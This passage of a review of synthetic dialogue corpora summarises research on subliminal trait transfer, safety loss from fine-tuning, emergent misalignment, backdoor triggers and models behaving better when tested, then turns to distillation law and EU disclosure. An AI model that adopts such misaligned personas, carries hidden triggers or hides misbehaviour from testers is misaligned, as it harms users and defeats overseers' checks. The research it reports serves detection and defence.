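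The widest such ban that Kim and Choi tested still reduced the trait passed to a student to a quarter of its former strength, even though most of the differences between teachers remained in the text. They also found a small group of components inside the teacher that put the trait into its output. Replacing the activity of these components while the teacher wrote numbers halved the transfer. A teacher that generates dialogue can hardly do without large parts of its vocabulary, so the second method may be more practical, but it requires access to the teacher's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot don't have.

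Another option is to mask divergence tokens, as Schrodi and colleagues did. They also found that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers suppressed most of the effect. Mixing teachers is easy for a corpus builder and also makes the dialogues more varied, but it would help less if all the teachers had the same trait.

In inoculation prompting, developers add the instruction that produces the trait, such as "You love owls", to the student's training examples. The student can then associate the teacher's peculiarities with that instruction and is less likely to show them without it. Developers have to know the trait to use this method, and if they know it, they could instead test for it directly or choose another teacher.

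### Finding a trait that nobody has named

In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that requirement. Their method, STIFLE, relies on the idea that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes, while the skills it passes on vary from task to task.

A developer has one teacher generate datasets for several different tasks, fine-tunes the same base model on each, and records how the weights change. The average change includes both the trait and useful skills. To separate them, STIFLE reduces the parts of the average that differ most between datasets:

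*û* = *S*⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖*S*⁻¹Δ̄‖

Here Δ̄ is the average weight change and *S* measures how much the changes vary around it. Suppose the average has a trait component of 2 and a coding-skill component of 10, with variances of 0.1 and 5. Dividing each component by its variance gives 20 and 2, so the result points mostly towards the trait.

The developer can then amplify this direction and read what the model writes. If the model starts bringing up owls in answers about other subjects, the trait is easy to recognize. Subtracting the direction removes the trait. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the method recovered hidden animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

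STIFLE always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no unwanted trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. It could also miss a trait that appears only in certain kinds of data. The tests used animal preferences, which are much easier to recognize in a model's answers than, say, a slight tendency to favor one company's products.

Other methods need less preparation. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student they tested, using only that student's weights. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method that recovers a written prompt reflecting the trait. This method also worked on preference data selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' technique, including when the models involved were different.

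Most published dialogue corpora come with no such test. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. This is straightforward for a corpus with one named teacher, such as UltraChat, but much harder for a collection that merges dialogues from many sources. Each teacher may have had its own system prompt, and the people who merged the data may never have seen it.

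## Fine-tuning on harmless-looking data that makes a model less safe

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait through patterns in the data that nobody can read. Readable content can also make a student less safe, even when every example looks harmless by itself. For example, it can make a chat model less likely to refuse dangerous requests.

### Ordinary instruction data

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured this effect in two safety-trained models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. They fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, the model-written set that OpenAI's moderation classifier rated almost entirely harmless, and on Dolly, a similar set written by people.

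The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Harmfulness rate before | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
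| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The "before" rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after training. Dolly's results show that a model can lose safety without training on model-written data. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse.

Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples in which the model plays an absolutely obedient character and carries out harmless requests. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged any of the examples. After fine-tuning on them for ten passes, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 87.3%. This was a deliberate attack, but a company that wants a very compliant assistant could write similar examples with no bad intentions.

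### Why models stop refusing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer models. Training on 100 Alpaca examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered unsafely from 6.2% to 75.4%, and the share for Qwen2.5-7B from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand didn't prevent this. A version of Llama trained on about 10,000 additional examples of refusals gave no unsafe answers at first, but 59.6% of its answers were unsafe after training on the 100 Alpaca examples.

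Guo and colleagues used a higher learning rate, smaller batches and five passes through the data, so these figures don't show that newer models are more fragile. This training also hurt the models in other ways, with Llama's score on a general knowledge test falling from 68.6% to 55.0%.

Careful selection of fine-tuning examples can reduce the harm to a model's safety, but the harm isn't confined to a few examples. One popular explanation is that a few unusual examples push the model's weights in a direction that conflicts with its safety training, in which case a corpus builder could find and delete them. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. The standard Llama model answered 76.2% of the harmful requests unsafely after fine-tuning on random examples, and 52.7% or 66.7% after fine-tuning on the selected ones, depending on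 the method. For the version with the most safety training, the second method's selection did more damage than random examples.

Guo and colleagues think that the fine-tuned model still recognizes dangerous requests, but that its last layers no longer turn this recognition into a refusal. They looked at the scores *z* that the model's internal state implies for possible first words, and compared words that begin a refusal with words that begin a compliant answer:

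*m* = max *z*(refusal words) − max *z*(compliance words)

The model tends to refuse if the margin *m* is positive at the last layer. After fine-tuning, the refusal scores still rose through the later layers, but the compliance scores rose higher. Replacing the last layer's activity with the original model's restored 96.9% of the lost margin. A large recovery is expected here, because the last layer's activity almost completely determines the next word.

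The ease of recovery is better evidence. When the researchers made each answer begin with an apology, the share of unsafe answers from the heavily safety-trained Llama fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, with no further training. In a version with less safety training, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. This fits another explanation that *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists, that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer.

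Adding examples of refusals helps, and the timing may matter. Qi and colleagues mixed 250 to 1,000 of them into Alpaca, which reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues trained on refusals after the ordinary examples instead. Ten refusals were enough to bring the rate of unsafe answers to zero after 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so they only weakly suggest that refusals work best at the end. The student may also start refusing harmless questions, which is worth checking for.

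LoRA reduced this kind of damage, though it can strengthen subliminal learning. With LoRA, Llama gave unsafe answers to only 2.4% of the requests after fine-tuning on 100 examples, but to 44.8% after 5,000. Corpora such as UltraChat contain far more than 5,000 examples.

### Emergent misalignment

The models in these experiments became more willing to help with harmful requests. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts behaving badly even in response to harmless requests.

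Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment or warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the same fine-tuning, the rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

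Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its answers. This is a reason to be careful when shortening dialogues. If a teacher asks for an example of bad pharmacy advice and a cleaning script deletes the opening turn, the remaining text shows an assistant giving bad advice for no apparent reason.

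In another comparison, models trained to comply with harmful requests didn't become broadly misaligned, and the insecure-code models still refused most such requests. Broad misalignment and compliance with harmful requests can evidently occur separately.

It's still unclear why the bad behavior spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) found that a model can learn to misbehave in only one area, but that this requires an extra penalty during training. General misalignment fits the training data better and is more stable. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect largely to a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that bad training examples strengthen.

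Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model adopts a whole new persona. They collected 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each was from the training data in the original model's internal representation:

distance = 1 − cos(*h*, *c*)

Here *h* is the vector for the prompt and *c* is the average vector for the training prompts. Prompts further from the training data led to less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Misalignment also fell by about half on average when the researchers changed the format of the data, turning bad medical advice into code or insecure code into advice.

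Most datasets in this research are at least partly model-written, and *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites evidence that model-written phrasing helps the effect spread. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on wrong answers written by people also became broadly misaligned, but often became incoherent as well. It is an open question whether synthetic data are more likely to cause broad misalignment than human-written data.

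### False answers with no harmful content

A careful reviewer can find the fault in most of these datasets. A security expert would notice the insecure code, and a doctor would notice the bad medical advice. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested answers that are merely false, such as a wrong solution to a school math problem.

Researchers sorted wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports into five levels of severity. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, a mild error was Madrid and an extreme one was "floating in the Gulf of Mexico". They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. After training on the mildest math errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst. In the earlier GPT-4o experiment, by contrast, subtly bad advice did slightly more damage than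 obviously bad advice. That advice was harmful as well as wrong, which may explain the difference.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the damage comes from training a model to state things it doesn't believe. To test this, they taught the model 12 individual falsehoods, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union, in two ways:

- **Instructed:** the prompt told the model that wrote the data to answer incorrectly on this subject and never admit it.
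- **Immersive:** the prompt described a world in which the claim was true, and told the model that it knew this.

The researchers removed the prompts before training, so the student saw only questions and answers. They then used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to score how true various statements seemed to the student:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones) / *s*

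The divisor *s* is the standard deviation of the scores on unrelated text. Among student models trained on the instructed data, those that still believed the truth more strongly after training tended to give misaligned answers more often, with a correlation of 0.96. The instructed data caused more misalignment than the immersive data for all 12 facts on Betley and colleagues' questions, and for 11 of the 12 on a second set of questions.

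The researchers then checked whether any screening method could pick out the more damaging version. They ran two text filters on datasets for seven of the facts, and on good and bad advice for comparison. The table shows the share of answers each filter flagged.

| Dataset | Llama Guard 4 | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False facts, highest share for any dataset | 2.25% | 1.25% |
| Bad medical advice | 75.8% | 95.5% |
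| Good medical advice | 18.3% | 0% |
| Risky financial advice | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Prudent financial advice | 48.8% | 0% |

Both filters therefore detect harmful advice, although Llama Guard seems to react partly to the topic. The filters flagged almost none of the false facts and didn't separate the two versions. A simple word-counting classifier told the versions apart with 89.3% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 59.6%, not far above chance, on a fact it hadn't seen, because it had mostly learned wording specific to each fact.

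The third method used persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. The researchers ran each dataset through the model before fine-tuning and measured how far its activity moved along eight of these vectors. Both false versions scored higher than true ones on traits including dishonesty and hallucination, so the method detected falsehood, but it didn't reliably show which false version would do more damage. Only sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree) differed consistently between the two across the seven facts, and that may simply reflect the instruction never to qualify the claim.

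A fact-checking filter would catch both versions of the Brexit data. It would be less useful to a company that fine-tunes its chatbot on new prices or a change in the law. The new answers are true, but a model trained on the old ones may treat them as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest checking both whether the model repeats an update and whether it treats the update as true.

The explanation based on belief needs more testing. All the training used LoRA, and the models came from only two families. Subliminal learning might also contribute, because the instructed data came from a copy of the student's base model that had been told to mislead.

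### Predicting misalignment from the data

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict, before training, whether a dataset would make a model less safe. They fine-tuned 17 models, using 32 datasets in all, and tested each model for 16 kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, each with exactly one misaligned option. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that training on a given dataset would clearly make a given model choose that option more often.

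Leading language models were poor at predicting whether a behavior would increase when they only read 100 examples and gave a probability. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, ranked a case in which the behavior increased above one in which it didn't about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chen and colleagues did better by dividing the problem into four numbers:

- α, how often this behavior had increased in earlier experiments
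- γ, how consistently the dataset encourages the behavior, as judged by a language model that searches the data
- *B*, the highest such score for any of the behaviors
- *b*, how often the untrained model already picks the misaligned option

A logistic regression combines them:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where *s* = *w*₀ + *w*₁α + *w*₂γ + *w*₃*B* + *w*₄*b*

The weights *w* come from experiments on weaker models. On stronger models and unfamiliar datasets, this forecaster ranked about 80% of such pairs correctly, compared with about 74% without the two numbers that require reading the data. α is the same for every dataset, so α alone can't help anyone choose between two corpora.

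The researchers then used the forecasts to clean data. They first made a mixture in which half the rows were harmless, a quarter were sycophantic business advice, and a quarter were deliberately poor coding answers. Adding the forecast to a classifier's prompt raised the share of the poor coding answers it found from 2% to 21%.

The more practical test used 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had all passed OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-based filter removed 244 of them. To test whether this worked better than chance, Chen and colleagues also tried removing 244 at random. The table shows the average increase, in percentage points, in how often the trained models chose the misaligned option.

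| Model | All 1,000 rows | 244 flagged rows removed | 244 random rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The filter clearly helped the smallest model. For GPT-4.1, random deletion worked better, and the researchers have no tested explanation. They also tested GPT-4.1 in 1,500 simulated conversations per version of the data, using Petri, a tool in which one model talks to the student and another grades the student's behavior. On a 1-to-10 scale of concerning behavior, the average score was 2.82 before training, 2.95 after training on all the rows and 2.91 after filtering. The difference between the last two could easily be due to chance.

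UltraChat may have contained little for the filter to remove. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its rows with sycophantic advice, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. The method therefore looks promising for a corpus with a real fault, but there is little reason yet to delete a quarter of a corpus that appears clean.

Other evidence also suggests that screening the data isn't enough. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a stress test at Anthropic in which training data passed a safety monitor and still made a small model misaligned.

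### Testing the student as well as the data

The alternative is to train the student and see how it behaves. This works whatever caused the problem, without the tester having to find the responsible examples. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that the misalignment in their students was broad enough for standard tests to detect. In an experiment Anthropic published in January 2026, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones.

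A test needs at least two kinds of questions, harmful requests and open questions, because a model can lose its refusals without becoming broadly misaligned, or become broadly misaligned and still refuse. Only the answers to open questions revealed the problem in the false-fact students. On a benchmark of harmful requests, scored from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst), all the scores were low. The student with false beliefs about Brexit scored 0.042, compared with 0.020 for one trained on the truth. For a false claim about German cannabis law, the student with the false belief scored lower, at 0.018 compared with 0.038.

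The tester should also ask the same questions before and after fine-tuning, with the system prompt that will be used for real users. If the student has become less safe, a little more training may repair it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

That repair may be incomplete. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite experiments in which later training on harmless data, or mixing such data in from the start, hid the misalignment from general tests without removing it. The models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their original training data. Betley and colleagues saw a similar pattern in some of their models trained on insecure code, which seemed fine when asked ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers when asked to reply as Python code.

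Someone can also create this kind of weakness deliberately. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose harmfulness rate was 4.2% on their ordinary test, but 63.3% when three secret words followed each request. A tester who didn't know the words would probably have approved the model.

Short tests can miss effects too. In Chen and colleagues' simulated conversations, filtering appeared to help slightly when the conversations could run to 30 turns, but not when they were limited to 10. Capable models may also notice that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (2026) that this may be more common than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

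Knowing the training data makes such contexts easier to find. If a student learned from pharmacy dialogues, the tester can put open questions into the same format, with the same kind of customer and style of answer. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* suggests that prompts close to the training data are the most likely to produce unsafe behavior. A company that downloads a student without its corpus has to guess what those prompts are.

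## Terms of use, distillation disputes and disclosure rules

Anyone training a student model also has legal reasons to find out which model generated the data. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models generated many of the corpora in earlier sections, both limit how customers may use the text they pay for.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover ChatGPT and other services for individuals. Their list of banned activities includes "Use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI." It also includes collecting output automatically, so a script that harvested conversations from a personal ChatGPT account would break the terms whatever the data were for.

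Corpus builders usually pay for API access, which is covered by a separate agreement for businesses and developers. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI repeats the ban on competing models, with two exceptions. Customers may use the output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. They may also train models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. A team could therefore have GPT label its dialogues and train a toxicity classifier on the labels for its own use. If the team published the classifier, it would lose the exception and might have to argue that the classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI's moderation service.

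Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing AI models unless Anthropic approves. They also may not help anyone else do so.

The two bans differ slightly. OpenAI restricts what customers do with the output, while Anthropic restricts their reasons for using the service. Suppose a shop saves Claude's chats with its customers and later trains a chatbot on them. It could argue that it never accessed Claude in order to build a competitor, though Anthropic might well disagree. That argument wouldn't help with OpenAI, because the only question would be whether the new chatbot competes.

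OpenAI's business agreement doesn't define "compete", so it can be hard to tell whether a model competes with ChatGPT. A general chatbot for the public clearly does. Stolte and Fetzer's student model is a harder case because it only fills in clinic forms, but a clinic could also use ChatGPT for that job.

Either company can suspend a customer who breaks these rules. OpenAI can also seek compensation for indirect losses such as lost profits, which its business agreement otherwise mostly excludes. Both companies send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private, so it may be a long time before a public ruling clarifies what counts as competing.

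### Contract and copyright

A contract binds only the people and companies that agreed to it, while copyright applies to everyone but covers only text that qualifies. OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers whatever rights the companies have in the output, "if any", and OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same promise. The caution makes sense because US copyright law requires a human author. If a model wrote a whole conversation from a short template, probably nobody owns the copyright.

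A customer who owns a chatbot's output is still bound by the provider's terms, which may prohibit using that output to train a competing model. Anthropic also transfers its rights in the output only to customers who comply with its terms.

It's less clear whether OpenAI's terms restrict someone who downloads a corpus that another person generated. In *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*, Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, argues that they don't. He says the person who generated the data can release it under a permissive licence, and others can then potentially train competing models on it.

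OpenAI's business agreement gives Hartford's argument some support. It defines output as a response to the customer's own input, so the ban doesn't obviously cover a developer who downloads UltraChat, even one with an OpenAI account. The person who publishes a corpus is more exposed, especially under Anthropic's rule against helping others. But Hartford's argument comes from a blog post, not a court ruling, and a provider could try other legal claims, such as that the downloader encouraged a customer to break a contract.

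### What a research-only licence settles

Xu and colleagues released Baize's weights for research use only, and its dialogues under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A company that put Baize into a product would go beyond what these terms permit.

A non-commercial licence doesn't determine what OpenAI permits. Xu and colleagues' statement on legality mentions Meta's licence for LLaMA, the model they fine-tuned, but not OpenAI's terms. OpenAI bans competing models whether or not anyone makes money from them, so its terms might rule out a free research chatbot but allow a company's internal tool for sorting email.

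The licence on the dialogues may also be weaker than it looks. A Creative Commons licence permits uses that copyright would otherwise prevent. If nobody owns the copyright in a dialogue, people may not need permission to use it. The seeds are different because real people wrote the questions on Quora and Stack Overflow. Xu and colleagues say that self-chat avoids third-party copyright problems only if the seed dataset is properly licensed.

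The Baize paper also presents the research-only rule as a safety measure, because anyone who changes the model's standing prompt might remove the protection it provides. The rule may discourage careful companies, but it can't stop anyone who has downloaded the weights.

### The accusations of 2026

In 2026, governments began to dispute who may train on whose output. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) puts the total at over 16 million exchanges, from about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. That is about 11 times the number of dialogues in UltraChat, though an exchange is shorter than a dialogue. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had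 systematically harvested its models' output.

The statement quoted in Fortune (2026) refers only to Anthropic's terms of service and its limits on which regions may use Claude. Fortune described the accusation as one of violating "corporate law", but breaking a contract is not the same as breaking a law. These companies would have breached the regional limits even if they had never trained a model on Claude's answers.

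The US government then took up the complaint. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in April Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, sent federal agencies a memo making this accusation against mostly China-based groups. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a longer joint advisory, which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The agencies allege that the six extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, "[l]ikely with Chinese government awareness". Some of the alleged copying concerns dialogue. Alibaba, for example, allegedly used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' customer service conversations.

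The agencies list the models and skills involved for DeepSeek and Moonshot but don't give their evidence, and some details are puzzling. They say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, after that period and months after R1's first release in January. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the mismatch. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence. These problems are a reason to be careful with the details, but they don't show that the main accusation is false.

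The agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This could also affect ordinary corpus builders. An automated detector might mistake a researcher for a distiller if they send 100,000 prompts from one template. Their corpus could then contain deliberate flaws, which a toxicity filter would be unlikely to find.

### China's defence, and how much distillation explains

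Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation. China's commerce ministry said that month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method", and the three US agencies also accept that it is legitimate and useful. They object to the scale of the copying and the lack of permission.

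Sources disagree more about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. The US agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy and say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

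Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but neither the review nor the number of tokens measures how much the practice improved the models. Billions of tokens are a small share of a large model's training data, but a small, well-chosen dataset can make a big difference. In Gudibande and colleagues' experiment, about 6,000 questions and answers noticeably improved a student model's factual accuracy. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, and only the developers can do that.

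### Do distilled models lose the teacher's safeguards?

Kratsios has also warned that distillation can strip away a model's built-in safeguards, according to RTTNews' *Concerns Raised Over AI Model Theft Campaigns Linked To China*. This is plausible because a developer who wants a teacher model's coding ability will mostly collect answers about code, which contain few refusals. The student model would then need its own safety training.

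But the experiments in earlier sections don't show that distillation itself removes safeguards. Training on ChatGPT's answers made the original LLaMA less toxic, and Qi and colleagues' safety-trained models became less safe after training on either human-written or model-written data. The loss of safety therefore seems to come more from further training in general than from copying a commercial model.

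If a Chinese model answers more dangerous requests than Claude, the cause may be that its developer did less safety training, rather than distillation. A fair test of distillation's effect would start with two copies of one base model, train one on the teacher's answers and the other on similar answers from people, and then send both the same harmful requests.

### What the European Union asks developers to disclose

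The EU's AI Act may make it easier to find out which models a student model learned from. It requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

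In the template, the company states whether it generated synthetic data for training, or had someone else do so, and what type of data it was. It must name any general-purpose models on the market that produced the data. A developer that trained a model on Claude's answers without permission and offered that model in Europe would have to either reveal this or publish an incomplete summary.

Naming the teacher model would also help with safety. Subliminal learning is strongest when teacher and student share a base model, so an outside tester who knows which model was the teacher has a better idea of which traits to look for.

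Another part of the template is for a general description of how the company avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The company doesn't have to report the filter's recall or the number of items removed. Much of the content that worries corpus builders is legal, such as bad career advice or a bleak answer to a lonely person.

Many of the models in this field probably fall outside the rules. The disclosure duty applies to providers of general-purpose models, not to people who publish datasets. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. A small team training a student model with LoRA would use far less. A company that downloaded UltraChat would probably list it as a public dataset, so its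 summary might not mention that ChatGPT wrote the conversations.

### Multi-SFT: rebuilding SODA without a commercial teacher

Another response is to avoid restricted models. In October 2026 Baiamonte and colleagues released Multi-SFT, a collection of 502,818 instructions and answers in five European languages that companies can use commercially. They considered 59 existing datasets and rejected 45, mostly because proprietary models had written some of the content. Many such datasets carry a permissive licence anyway, so a dataset's licence does not reliably show what its users may do.

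The team generated the dialogues by rerunning SODA's method with Mistral-Small-3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters. A second open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, cleaned up the text and filtered out profanity. The team also replaced the American names with ones that suited each language.

The only safety check described for the dialogues is a profanity filter. It is much narrower than either of SODA's two safety filters and would probably let through a polite conversation in which someone plans to stop taking their medication.

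Baiamonte and colleagues put more work into safety elsewhere in the collection. They included 5,414 harmful or provocative requests with safe answers, about 1% of the total, and people reviewed all of them. In one request, a bookshop owner asks how to discourage a customer whose wheelchair blocks the aisles. The answer explains that this would be discriminatory and suggests changing the shop's layout.

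These examples seem to have helped. The researchers trained nine base models on Multi-SFT and, separately, on the original English versions of the same datasets. On a safety test in five languages, all nine models scored higher when trained on Multi-SFT, averaging 52.7 compared with 37.2 for the English versions. The nine models' official chat versions averaged 39.9.

The improvement doesn't show that data from open models is safer. One of the original datasets, AdvBench, pairs harmful requests with unsafe answers, which Baiamonte and colleagues replaced with refusals. If the comparison models trained on the original answers, they were learning to comply with harmful requests. They were also trained only on English, while the test covered five languages.

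Even this collection isn't completely independent of commercial models. Its dialogues follow SODA's method, and OpenAI's GPT-3 generated most of the knowledge graph that supplied SODA's seeds. Alibaba is one of the six companies that the US agencies accuse, and they allege that it used distillation to improve the Qwen models. Qwen's licence states what Alibaba allows, but not whether Alibaba had permission to use all its training data. Baiamonte and colleagues checked the documentation of each dataset they considered, but acknowledge that this can't always establish which model wrote the text.
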